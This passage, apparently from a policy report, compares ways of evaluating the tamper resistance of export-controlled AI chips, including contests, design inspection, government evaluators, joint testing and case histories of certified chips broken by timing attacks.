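If chip A has survived 20 attempts and chip B five, both vendors can advertise an unbroken chip. But nearly half of competent teams might still be able to break B. If 20% of them could, B would still survive five attempts about a third of the time. If ten smuggling groups then tried with the same success rate, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would succeed.

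Small contests can also make equally strong chips look different. Suppose five teams attack each chip, and two break B while none break A. If the chips were equally strong, both breaks would be of B 22% of the time. With 20 attempts on each chip, five breaks of B and none of A would be much better evidence that A is stronger, because all five would be of B only about 2% of the time if the chips were equally strong.

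Usually nobody knows how many serious attempts a bounty programme has attracted, so a regulator can't calculate the bound. The attempts may not be independent either. Twenty teams with the same voltage-glitching equipment may all fail for the same reason, and their failures would not be evidence that the chip resists laser attacks.

Failed attacks also become weaker evidence of security as tools improve, because a chip that withstood 20 attempts before researchers had AI tools might not withstand the next 20. Tattikota and Immler used Anthropic's Claude and found that AI greatly increased what an analyst could do, though people still had to provide the main insights and direction. Google is shifting its rewards towards flaws that automated AI tools struggle to find.

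### A fair contest between vendors

A regulator that wanted to compare vendors would have to run the contest itself. It would set the same task for every vendor's chip, such as answering a location challenge from an ordinary computer with a key extracted from the chip, and give teams the same prize, number of samples, level of documentation and time for each. With two vendors, each team should attack both chips, because otherwise the better-known brand might attract the better teams. Half the teams should start with one chip and half with the other. Judges should score every success by the same rules and record its fixed and per-chip costs separately.

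Teams should register before they start, log their hours, and get paid for a proper report even if they fail. Otherwise the regulator will hear mostly about successes. If teams were paid only a prize and had a 10% chance of getting it, the prize would have to be $50 million to make a $5 million attack worth attempting. Paying teams for their time and adding a bonus for success would be cheaper, and every team that succeeds should get the bonus.

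The cost of samples is a serious obstacle. A hundred RP2350s cost about $110, while a hundred of vendor A's chips cost $3 million at the $30,000 each assumed earlier. AMD tells researchers to buy their own samples, and a single $30,000 chip would use up its entire top prize. If 20 teams each needed five chips from each vendor, the samples would cost $4.5 million in total, including $1.5 million for vendor B's chips at the $15,000 each assumed earlier.

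The vendors should pay, since they profit from the exports, but the regulator should buy the chips through normal channels so vendors can't pick unusually strong ones. Apple already supplies special research iPhones to qualified researchers, according to PhoneArena's *Apple just made finding iPhone bugs more profitable than ever* (2025). Physical attacks destroy many samples, so teams should test firmware attacks remotely where they can, as in FETT, and save the chips for work that needs them.

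Disclosing flaws is harder for chips than for software. Pwn2Own gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before the organisers publish it, but a vendor can't patch a root of trust's permanent code, and smugglers won't return vulnerable chips. Findings can also get out early. Childs notes that attackers later exploited the SharePoint flaws that contestants had demonstrated in 2025. When the 2026 event ran out of places, some rejected researchers published their attacks, including some on Nvidia products, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026). A regulator running a contest would need a confidential way to accept findings from researchers it didn't select.

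If a vendor controls what researchers may disclose, a regulator might not hear about a serious weakness that the vendor already knows about. AMD's bug bounty terms forbid researchers to discuss a flaw without AMD's consent, even if AMD rules it out of scope. SC Media's *AMD faces backlash over denied bug bounty and changed disclosure rules* describes a researcher who waited through a 124-day embargo and was refused a $10,000 bounty because the attack was out of scope, although AMD fixed the flaw.

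The regulator should receive each report at the same time as the vendor and decide how long the details stay confidential, up to a fixed limit. A team could prove an attack by extracting the key from a fresh chip in front of judges, without handing over its software. Tattikota and Immler offered Raspberry Pi's organisers a similar read-only inspection, partly because they worried that a ready-made tool would let others sell key extraction as a service. The regulator could then publish the number of attempts, the hours spent and the general type of attack. If it also named the chip, smugglers would know which one to buy, so it should be ready to suspend exports of that chip on the same day.

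## Design inspection: showing evaluators a chip's secrets without losing them

People who attack a chip from outside spend much of their time working out its layout. Plin needed a sensitive infrared camera to find the circuits that control debugging on the RP2350. An evaluator with the layout could have looked them up. Access to source code and layouts lets a laboratory find more flaws in the same number of weeks, but results are hard to compare when vendors grant different amounts of access.

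Suppose vendor A's chip has five exploitable flaws and vendor B's has ten. A hands over its source code, which gives a team a 60% chance of finding each flaw in three months. B supplies only sealed chips, which lowers the chance to 20%. The team will find three flaws in A's chip on average and two in B's, so the chip with twice as many flaws looks safer. The team also has an 11% chance of finding nothing in B's chip, compared with 1% for A's.

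Giving evaluators the design partly makes up for their having less time than a smuggler, who may have years, and for the risk that an attacker will steal the design. Designs do leak. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and said it had taken about a terabyte of data. The stolen data included certificates for signing software, which criminals then used to sign malware. B could still reply that a test on sealed chips is more realistic because a smuggler won't have the source code either, but the smuggler's extra time and the risk of theft weaken that argument.

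### What Common Criteria makes a vendor reveal

Common Criteria groups its demands for design evidence under the code ADV, for "development". They grow with the evaluation assurance level.

| Level | What the vendor has to show, beyond the level before |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | A basic description of the interfaces to the security functions |
| EAL2 | The main subsystems, and an argument that nobody can bypass the security functions |
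| EAL3 | More detail on the interfaces and subsystems |
| EAL4 | A description of individual modules, and the source code or circuit design of all the security functions |
| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a structured notation, and evidence that the internal structure is orderly |
| EAL6 | A complete mapping from the design description to the code or circuits, and a formal model of the security policy |
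| EAL7 | A formal specification of the interfaces and the high-level design |

Even at EAL4, the vendor only has to map a sample of the code or circuits to the design description, so two laboratories may read different parts closely. The requirement also applies only inside the boundary defined in the security target, so a vendor that draws the boundary tightly around its key store can keep the rest of the chip private.

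Profiles that require only AVA_VAN.1, like the two nearest to AI chips, generally make vendors disclose little more than the interface description. A regulator who wants evaluators to see the root of trust's design would have to require this of every vendor in the new profile. If one vendor could refuse, the regulator would have to either test vendors unequally or give them all the same shallow test.

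### Ways to limit disclosure

The usual method is a confidentiality agreement, under which the laboratory keeps the design on isolated computers and sometimes employs only people with security clearance. This gives evaluators the most freedom, since they can run their own tools on the files for months. It also puts a complete copy outside the vendor's control, and the engineers will still remember what they read if a rival becomes their next client. For a comparison, the agreement must also let the laboratory give the regulator its findings on both vendors, which an ordinary one might forbid.

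Instead of handing over copies, a vendor can set up a reading room on its own premises. Microsoft lets governments read its source code in rooms it calls transparency centres. The evaluators normally work on the vendor's computers and leave with notes at most. This makes serious testing hard, because they may be unable to build the firmware or run their own analysis software. The vendor can also see which files they open, and so learn what worries them. If vendor A's reading room has good search tools and vendor B's has a slow document viewer, the two have not given equal access, even if the same rules apply to both.

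Cloud companies have tried a third arrangement. In an account published by IOActive (2023), a former security chief of Microsoft's cloud and AI group recalls that every device, including processors, GPUs and drives, needed a clean security assessment before it could enter an Azure data centre. These assessments did not scale. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, responded with a common review scheme called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). According to the project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, one aim is to weaken the competitive objections that stop vendors from sharing source code.

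The vendor picks a review firm from an approved list, and the two agree on what the review will cover. The firm examines the code, the vendor fixes what it can, and the firm checks the fixes. The vendor then gets a confidential full report, and the public gets a short signed one. The short report identifies the firmware by its cryptographic fingerprint. A chip's attestation contains fingerprints too, so a regulator could check that an exported chip runs the reviewed version.

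SAFE is much less useful for ranking vendors. *OCP SAFE How To*, by the review firm NCC Group, explains that nobody passes or fails. The vendor's choice of reviewer and scope also affects how many flaws turn up. IOActive (2026) advises that a root of trust should ideally get a review of its circuit-design code as well as side-channel and fault-injection tests, but a vendor could complete a SAFE review of its firmware without any of these. IOActive's public example is a threat-modelling report for SK hynix, a maker of memory and storage, so a regulator can't learn anything about accelerators from it. To find out which AI-chip vendors have taken part, officials should ask each one for its signed reports and check what the reviewers covered.

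The vendor could instead publish only the security-critical part of the design. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee processor in a dedicated block that anyone may audit, while the rest of the accelerator stays secret. However, an attacker may find a separate block easier to disable than security functions spread throughout the chip. Baker and colleagues say that thoroughly vetted open designs for signed boot and tamper protection still need to be developed. Publication gives every evaluator the same access, but it also gives that access to people working for smugglers. The connections between the open block and the rest of the chip remain hidden, so an undetected flaw there could let an owner bypass the block even if the block itself is secure.

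The most ambitious idea is to prove something about a design without showing it. The vendor publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the design but doesn't reveal it, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the regulator that the committed design has a certain property, such as never sending the device key to an output pin. In 2022 Ning Luo and colleagues showed how to prove in zero knowledge that a logical formula has no solution, and many hardware-verification questions can be put in that form. But these tools are research prototypes, and the formula for a commercial accelerator would be enormous. The property also has to be stated mathematically, and resistance to lasers can't be, at least not without a good model of what lasers do to circuits.

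### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The longest public record of a government inspecting one vendor's secrets comes from telecoms. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British networks. Its inspectors needed the same clearance as intelligence officers, but Huawei employed them and paid for everything. ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013) quotes a parliamentary committee's complaint that Huawei was "effectively policing themselves".

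The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) explains that a government review decided to keep the inspectors on Huawei's payroll to preserve their access. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated showing code to outsiders. In 2014, the government added an oversight board chaired by the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency (now called the NCSC), with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the evaluation centre's independence every year and found no major problems.

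The inspectors had unusually good access to Huawei's source code, equipment and engineers, in a building that both the British government and Huawei's headquarters had approved for holding the code. In 2018, a staff of 38 completed 39 product evaluations.

The inspectors still had trouble establishing that they were reading the right code. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2018 that Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only a subset of it. When the company delivered everything again, every new package contained more code than before. The inspectors also wanted to compile the source themselves and check that the result matched the software in British networks. For four trial products, Huawei's engineers at first couldn't produce the same software twice from their own code. After a lot of work, the two sides managed it for one product, but no British operator could install that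 version because it depended on other software the operators didn't have.

The reasons were mundane problems with the build process. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes build machines cluttered with leftovers from earlier projects, and outdated compilers that could give different results from the same input. It concludes that it was hard to be confident that even different installations of similar Huawei equipment were about equally secure. After years of privileged access, evaluators still hadn't solved the problem of equivalence within a single vendor.

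Access did help in other ways. In 2018 the inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. In one mobile base station's software they counted 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The inspectors also found places where programmers had redefined a "safe" memory function to call the unsafe one, so anyone reading the main code would still have seen the safe name. The NCSC did not think the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

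By 2020 the inspectors had matched eight builds. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* calls this a "bespoke project" that Huawei might not sustain, and notes that Britain's four operators were running five versions of one 5G base station. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei had fixed all the reported vulnerabilities, but that the board saw no overall improvement in quality. Throughout these years the board offered only "limited assurance".

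Britain dropped Huawei from its 5G networks because of a change in the hardware. American sanctions in May 2020 cut Huawei off from the usual tools for designing and making chips. The NCSC judged that the centre would have to examine untested replacement tools, and that gaining confidence in the resulting equipment "may be impossible". Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei from those networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The centre kept working on the Huawei equipment still in British networks. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the American sanctions list, and in 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board still called it essential.

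Huawei was the only vendor for which the NCSC had agreed a special regime. Nokia and Ericsson did not undergo the same eight years of scrutiny, so there is no count of their flaws to compare with Huawei's. A regulator that inspected only the AI-chip vendor it distrusted would have the same one-sided record.

The matching problem should be easier for AI chips if the regulator limits it to the root of trust, which runs far less code than a base station. The regulator could require vendors to make that code compile to an identical file every time, then compare the file's fingerprint with the one in the chip's attestation.

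### Does the silicon match the design?

A fingerprint of the firmware doesn't verify the circuits underneath. Somebody at the factory could have altered them, or the vendor could have shown evaluators one design and manufactured another. To check, a laboratory destroys the chip by grinding or etching it away layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the layout.

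The best public test is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium published in 2023. It used four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). One team made 40 small changes to the chips' layout files, and the other had to find them by comparing the files with microscope images of the chips. The second team found 37, and all three it missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, the most advanced. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip.

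That is a very good result for older chips, and I would expect a regulator to be tempted to extrapolate it.

Accelerators are harder to inspect. The H100's process is about a decade newer than 28 nanometres, and its finest wires are roughly a third as far apart, so imaging them in the same relative detail takes about nine times as many pixels per square millimetre. One false alarm per 3,000 cells would also be unmanageable on a whole accelerator, because a chip with three billion cells would produce a million false alarms. A security processor with 300,000 cells would produce about 100, which a small team could examine by hand. Checking only the security processor is realistic, but it would miss a change elsewhere on the chip that bypasses that processor.

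Some changes barely show in the images. For example, an attacker can alter the chemical doping of a transistor without moving any wires. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says that advanced imaging could reveal this in theory, but that doing so would be extremely difficult for large modern designs. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which reuses the images from Puschner's study to examine swaps between similar-looking cells, predicts that doping-sensitive images of an entire die would be costly and hard to obtain. The chip's built-in self-test can't rule out such a change either, because an attacker can design the change so that the test still gives the expected answer.

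The number of chips the laboratory must destroy depends on how it suspects the vendor cheated. A change in the masks, the stencils that print the circuits, affects every chip made with them, so a few samples are enough. If the vendor might have mixed a small number of altered chips into a shipment, the laboratory would need to examine about 300 chips and find that they all match to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were altered. At $30,000 each, 300 of vendor A's chips would cost $9 million.

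Evaluators mostly read design code, not layouts, so even a perfect match between silicon and layout doesn't show that the chip matches the code they read. Chip companies have software that checks the layout against the design code during development, using files they already hold. Baker and colleagues list doing this check from a scan of the finished chip as an open research problem.

### What vendors object to

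Vendors' main worry is that a rival will learn how their chips work. An accelerator's design is worth billions, and some of it belongs to suppliers who never agreed to an inspection. The strongest reply is that evaluators don't need to see most of the design. The arithmetic units and memory system, where the commercial value is, matter little to a location check. Metering is more awkward, because the counters sit next to those units. Vendors also already trust outsiders with their layouts. Nvidia and AMD both send complete layouts to TSMC, which couldn't manufacture their chips without them.

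Leaks to governments are harder to dismiss. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) asks whether the Banbury inspectors' real job was to find flaws that British spies could use. The blog offers no evidence beyond the inspectors' high clearance. But the oversight board acknowledges that the centre may delay telling Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance, and that it did so in 2019. The stated purpose was to let British networks protect themselves first. A vendor cannot verify that the details are used only for that purpose during the delay.

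Other governments could demand the same access. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia would find it difficult to refuse Beijing an inspection it had granted Washington. Publishing the security block avoids this, because every government sees the same thing. For whatever stays secret, the regulator could offer a fixed deadline for telling the vendor about any flaw, and have one cleared laboratory inspect every vendor's designs under the same rules.

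## Government evaluators compared with commercial laboratories

A government agency could be the one cleared laboratory that inspects every vendor's designs. Agencies already inspect the encryption equipment that protects their countries' secrets, and they may know of attacks that commercial laboratories have never seen. But some also break into foreign equipment, which gives buyers abroad a reason to doubt those agencies' findings about a chip.

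### How states test equipment for their own secrets

Type 1 is the NSA's certification for equipment that encrypts classified information. NSA's *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program*, a web page archived in 2012, describes one route for vendors (COMSEC is short for communications security). The vendor fills in a questionnaire and submits a detailed proposal. Because the agency has limited resources, it evaluates only the products that would help government users most. NSA's *User Partnership Program* describes another arrangement, in which a government department pays for the development while the NSA sets the requirements and tests the result.

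The requirements are secret. Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series* (2023), a white paper from a defence-electronics supplier, adds that a new device normally needs sponsorship from a major government programme. It cites a developer's estimate that development and certification take 18 months to two years. Some projects take longer. L3Harris (2025) describes the certification of its KSV-650 satellite encryption unit as the end of a multi-year programme.

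Britain and Germany have comparable schemes. Britain's evaluator, the NCSC, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, while Germany's BSI is a civilian agency under the interior ministry.

| | US Type 1 | British high-grade products | German approval for classified use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The NSA | The NCSC | BSI, sometimes with help from a laboratory it recognises |
| Access | Works with the developer before the design is final | Much the same | Design documents, with deeper access for higher classifications |
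| Whose requirements | The NSA's, which are secret | The NCSC's, mostly unpublished | BSI's, partly public for the lowest classification |
| Time | 18 months to several years, including development | No standard public figure | No standard public figure |
| What the public sees | Mostly vendors' announcements | Names of some products | A list of approved products, without the test reports |

An exported AI chip could hardly carry a Type 1 certificate. Curtiss-Wright explains that Type 1 devices can go to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand after a review, but that even Japan, France and Germany may be unable to get them. The system also relies on careful handling. Custodians are personally responsible for the equipment in their accounts, and the NSA supplies the keys for some devices. Designers have to plan for capture, since an aircraft can crash in enemy territory with its encryption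 unit on board. But the air force will usually know about the loss and can stop trusting the unit's keys, whereas a smuggler can keep a chip for years without the regulator knowing. A regulator could use the NSA's evaluators and methods, but it would need its own certificate.

### Two commercial products instead of one top-grade device

The NSA also has a faster route, called Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), which protects secrets with two layers of commercial encryption. For example, a laptop on a public network encrypts its traffic and sends it through a second encrypted tunnel, so an eavesdropper has to break both layers. The NSA considers this route first and keeps Type 1 for needs that commercial products can't meet.

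According to NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook*, each product needs a NIAP certificate and a FIPS certificate, and its vendor must agree to fix vulnerabilities promptly. NIAP evaluations must finish within 180 days. Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, reports that certification takes months, whereas it typically took "multiple years and millions of dollars" before. The estimate of months probably excludes FIPS validation, which ABI Research estimates takes 18 to 30 months.

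Government clients can choose among the listed products for each layer. The NSA therefore treats rival vendors' products as interchangeable without measuring whether they are equally hard to defeat. It can tolerate a weaker product on the list because an attacker who breaks it still has to break the other layer.

This only works if the layers fail for different reasons. If each design has a 10% chance of a flaw, as assumed earlier, there is a 1% chance that two independent layers both fail. If a fifth of each layer's risk comes from code they share, that chance rises to about 2.7%.

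The NSA used to require that the two layers come from different manufacturers. It now lets one manufacturer supply both if the code differs significantly and the manufacturer documents what the products have in common, including cryptographic hardware, software libraries and development teams. A version of the NSA's *Components List* archived in 2020 shows such approvals for Cisco and Samsung. Products from two manufacturers count as independent without this paperwork, which seems too generous, since the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL exposed equipment from both Cisco and Juniper in 2014.

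Layers can share a weak certification process too. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), NIAP certified two network-access products from Ivanti in February 2024, weeks after the company began disclosing serious flaws in them. The laboratory had done some retesting, but Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw two days later, which NIAP's officials didn't know about. Both products were still on NIAP's approved list in July 2025. CSfC has further requirements, so the Ivanti products wouldn't automatically have qualified for it, but every CSfC product goes through NIAP's process first.

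CSfC's design for stored data has a more basic limitation for governance features. It keeps the data on a lost device secret, but the NSA warns that it doesn't protect the device's integrity outside an approved user's control, so a thief might be able to alter the device. A location check has to withstand both data theft and tampering.

### Combining location checks with inspections

A chip regime could layer its checks in a similar way. Avellar and Grunewald suggest timed location checks as a continuous first line of detection, with periodic video inspections and on-site visits for high-risk exports or suspicious cases. Location checks and inspections fail for mostly different reasons. If someone uses a relay to defeat the location check, an inspector could still find that the chip is missing from its rack. A dummy server might get past the inspector, but it can't answer a signed challenge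 by itself.

The benefit of combining location checks with inspections depends on what triggers an inspection. Suppose a location check would catch 80% of diversions and an inspection would independently catch 70%. If inspectors visit every site and officials act on either alarm, a smuggler escapes 6% of the time. If inspectors visit only after the check raises an alarm, and officials act only when the inspection confirms it, the smuggler escapes 44% of the time, compared with 20% for the check alone and 30% for inspections alone. Some inspections should therefore be random.

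Serial numbers are easy to forge, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming a chip's identity with a signed attestation while it is running. But an owner who had extracted the device key could load it into a dummy server and pass both the inspection and the location check. Inspectors could make this harder by also giving the machine a job that only a real accelerator could finish in time.

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If an owner has removed 5% of the chips at a large site, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. But inspectors need to know which chips should be there, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the records of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally show what exporters shipped, not what a site holds now.

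BIS could also request particular chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which the operator already replaced about 0.45% a year, so they expect the extra work to be small. The owner has to deliver the physical chip, so a copied key is not enough. A smuggler might fly one chip back from China in time, but would struggle to return dozens requested on the same day.

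### What each kind of evaluator does better

The best argument for using a government evaluator to compare vendors is that one team could attack every vendor's chip with the same tools and the same access to designs. That team might also know what a hostile state can do, because its colleagues study that state's methods. Commercial laboratories can't match these advantages, though the ones that test smartcards probably get more practice at breaking commercial chips. Outsiders can't check which group is better, because intelligence agencies don't publish how often their attacks succeed.

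Secrecy also makes it hard for a vendor to challenge a bad result. If the NSA rated chip B below chip A because of a classified attack, B's vendor couldn't show that the same attack worked on A. With ENISA's public points table, the vendor could at least dispute the scoring.

Unlike most commercial laboratories, a government evaluator doesn't depend on the vendor for its fees, but it can face pressure from elsewhere in government. A department that has spent two years and a large budget on a device wants it to pass. With AI chips, the pressure might come from officials who want an American company to keep its export sales.

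Commercial laboratories have more capacity than government evaluators. NIAP has nine laboratories, while the NSA can turn away products that matter less to government users, and a small chip vendor might wait years for a test. BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who don't expect the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 to fully close the gap. The samples for the two-vendor contest proposed earlier would cost 1% of that sum, so finding people who can attack a root of trust is the harder problem.

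Avellar and Grunewald propose using accredited private auditors to reduce BIS's workload. Another IAPS report, by Aarne and Grunewald, develops the idea in detail. The auditors would check shipping documents, visit data centres, direct video walkthroughs and review how exporters vet their customers. No accreditation system exists yet. These auditors would help BIS find missing chips, but counting chips does not measure how hard it is to extract their keys, so laboratories would still have to test the hardware.

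If exporters chose and paid their auditors, lenient auditors would get more work. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a way to prevent this in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors to industrial plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. BIS could adopt the same rules and occasionally send two auditors to the same site to see whether they agree.

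The two routes can be combined. Government evaluators would attack the vendors' security processors, which come in only a few designs, and private laboratories and auditors would do the routine work on each new accelerator and data centre.

### When the evaluator wants a weakness kept

The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970. The company sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and customers chose it partly because Switzerland was neutral. The two agencies had many of the machines rigged so that they could read the messages. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

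The case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST standardised in 2006, is closer to certification. A year later two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen its constants could also know a secret number and use it to predict all future output from a short sample. In 2013 press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had written the standard and planted the weakness. NIST advised against using the method and later withdrew it. A laboratory checking conformity would have passed a chip that used the method, because the chip would have followed the standard exactly.

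An intelligence agency could have a similar motive with AI chips. A flaw in the root of trust might let it spy on foreign AI developers, so it could prefer to leave the flaw unrepaired and tell the regulator that the chip is sound. Britain's Huawei inspectors could already delay reporting flaws of national significance. Hiding flaws selectively would also distort comparisons between vendors. If the agency reported vendor A's flaw but hid vendor B's because B sold more chips to countries the agency wanted to watch, B's chips would look safer than A's.

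Other people can exploit a weakness that an agency leaves in place. In 2015 Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that intruders had replaced a constant in its version of Dual_EC_DRBG with their own. A smuggler could similarly exploit a flaw deliberately left unrepaired in a chip.

### The H20 dispute

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the company announced that it would resume selling its H20 chip in China. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied the allegation, and its chief security officer wrote a few days later that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any.

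News organisations reported in August that, despite the denial, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and that Nvidia had told some suppliers to pause production. Security may not have been the only motive, since Beijing also wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers.

An NSA certificate would not have helped in this dispute, because the suspected culprit was the American government. Even proof that the H20 had no hidden functions wouldn't have fully answered Beijing's concern, because a location check that works exactly as published still gives a foreign government information about Chinese data centres. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to make its monitoring software compulsory for some overseas customers will probably strengthen such suspicions, even though openly announced software is different from a hidden backdoor.

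### Joint evaluation by several states

If buyers don't trust one government, several governments could test the same chip. The EU already does this for equipment that protects its classified information. One member state evaluates the product, then a qualified authority from another member state, which had no part in designing or making it, evaluates it again. If AI chips were tested this way, the second state would be less likely to overlook a weakness that the first wanted to keep.

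Each state could pick chips at random from the same shipment, attack them in its own laboratory and report only whether it had succeeded and roughly what the attack cost. This limited report would keep its methods secret, and a state that claimed success could prove it on a fresh chip, like a team in the contest proposed earlier. But a state might stay silent about a flaw it hoped to exploit. It might also fail a foreign chip to help its own industry, so a rule that let a single state veto a certificate would be open to abuse.

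The hardest question is whether China should take part. Under American export controls, China is the most important potential attacker, and giving its evaluators design documents and practice chips would help it defeat the chips' governance features. Joint testing would make much more sense if a treaty limited both countries' AI development, because each would need to trust the other's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could vet monitoring devices together and build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, which would avoid some of the difficulty of trusting a rival's accelerators.

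*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that finding or creating an inspector that all the major powers trust would be extremely difficult. It proposes a fully open design that each state can audit for itself, and supply-chain monitoring that satisfies everyone. States would still have to check that the chips matched the design.

For export controls, joint evaluation by allied countries looks more practical. A buyer in Malaysia might accept a result from American, Dutch and Japanese evaluators more readily than one from the NSA alone. But the countries would have to agree beforehand what to do if one of them extracted a key and the others couldn't. The safest rule would be to base the rating on the cheapest demonstrated attack, because a smuggler needs only one that works.

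## The record: certified products that failed and how evaluations are gamed

A rating based on the cheapest demonstrated attack is only useful if evaluators find the cheap attacks. They have sometimes missed one in certified hardware for years. In other cases the flaw lay outside the boundary the vendor had drawn in its security target, so the laboratory's evaluation did not cover it. Better laboratories would catch more of the missed flaws, but they would not stop vendors from drawing narrow boundaries.

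| Product | Certificates | Flaw | Time unnoticed | Found by | Inside the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon security chips (EUCLEAK, 2024) | AVA_VAN.4 or 5 | Uneven timing in signatures | About 14 years | French security company | Yes |
| STMicroelectronics TPM (TPM-FAIL, 2019) | EAL4+, FIPS 140-2 | Uneven timing in signatures | About a year after its 2018 certificate | University researchers | Yes |
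| Athena IDProtect smartcard (Minerva, 2019) | EAL4+, FIPS 140-2 | Uneven timing in signatures | About 7 years after its 2012 certificate | University researchers | No |
| Taiwan's citizen cards (2013) | Chip EAL4+, card FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | Faulty random numbers | Up to 10 years | University researchers | Unclear |
| Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim USB drives (2010) | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | Password check that anyone could skip | Probably about two years | German security company | No |

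A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip that serves as the root of trust in most PCs and many servers. Of these products, it most resembles the part of an AI chip that would hold the device key.

### Three attacks on one kind of signature

EUCLEAK, TPM-FAIL and Minerva all target ECDSA, a common method of signing messages. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number k and calculates

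s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod N

Here d is the private key, h is a fingerprint of the message, and r and N are public. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d. An attacker can also find d by combining small leaks about k from many signatures. For example, if a chip signs slightly faster when k begins with zeros, an attacker can time thousands of signatures, keep the fastest and calculate d from them.

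A location check would give the owner plenty of data for this attack, because the chip has to sign one challenge after another and the owner can time every reply. A chip that always takes the same time to sign would resist the attack better and make relays easier to detect.

In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) extracted a key from the STMicroelectronics chip in 80 minutes by timing just under 40,000 signatures. They also recovered a key from Intel's firmware TPM over a local network in about five hours. The protection profile for TPMs explicitly covers timing attacks, so the evaluation of the STMicroelectronics chip missed a weakness it was supposed to catch. *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack* (Pwnie Awards, 2021) reports that an improved method later needed only 900 signatures from the same data, which would take less than two minutes to collect at the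 original speed.

The flaw in Infineon's chips was harder to find. To calculate k⁻¹, Infineon's cryptographic library repeated a division step whose duration depended on the numbers involved. The library first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but that number was too small to hide k completely. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a private key from a YubiKey, a popular login device, after a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements and about a day of calculation. The equipment cost roughly €40,000, though Roche thinks a €10,000 setup would have been enough.

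Roche estimates that the flawed library went through about 80 evaluations in 14 years. The paper's chart shows a total of 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports, so his estimate is about right if every version of the library has the flaw, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied. The 77 certification reports don't necessarily represent independent searches, because one pair of chip versions accounts for seven of them and laboratories can often reuse earlier results. If the searches had been independent, the formula used earlier for unclaimed prizes would put each one's chance of finding the flaw below 4%. It seems more likely that a few teams examined the disguise and judged it adequate, so later evaluators had little reason to examine it again.

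A laboratory that had found the attack would probably have had to fail the chips. Rough guesses for ENISA's factors (more than four months of expert work to find the attack, up to a week of a technician's time to repeat it, and specialised equipment for both) give the attack a score of 24, below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires.

### Flaws that nobody had asked the laboratory to find

The Athena card was much easier to break. In *Minerva*, Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues did it in about half an hour with 2,100 signatures and an ordinary card reader. The card and its library had three certificates between them, but none covered the flaw. The card's Common Criteria certificate explicitly excluded ECDSA from the security requirements. The library, which had its own certificate, offered "secure" and "fast" versions of the signing function, and the card used the fast ones despite a warning that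 they must not handle secure data. FIPS 140-2 didn't require the laboratory to test for this kind of leak, even though the card's documents described it as resistant.

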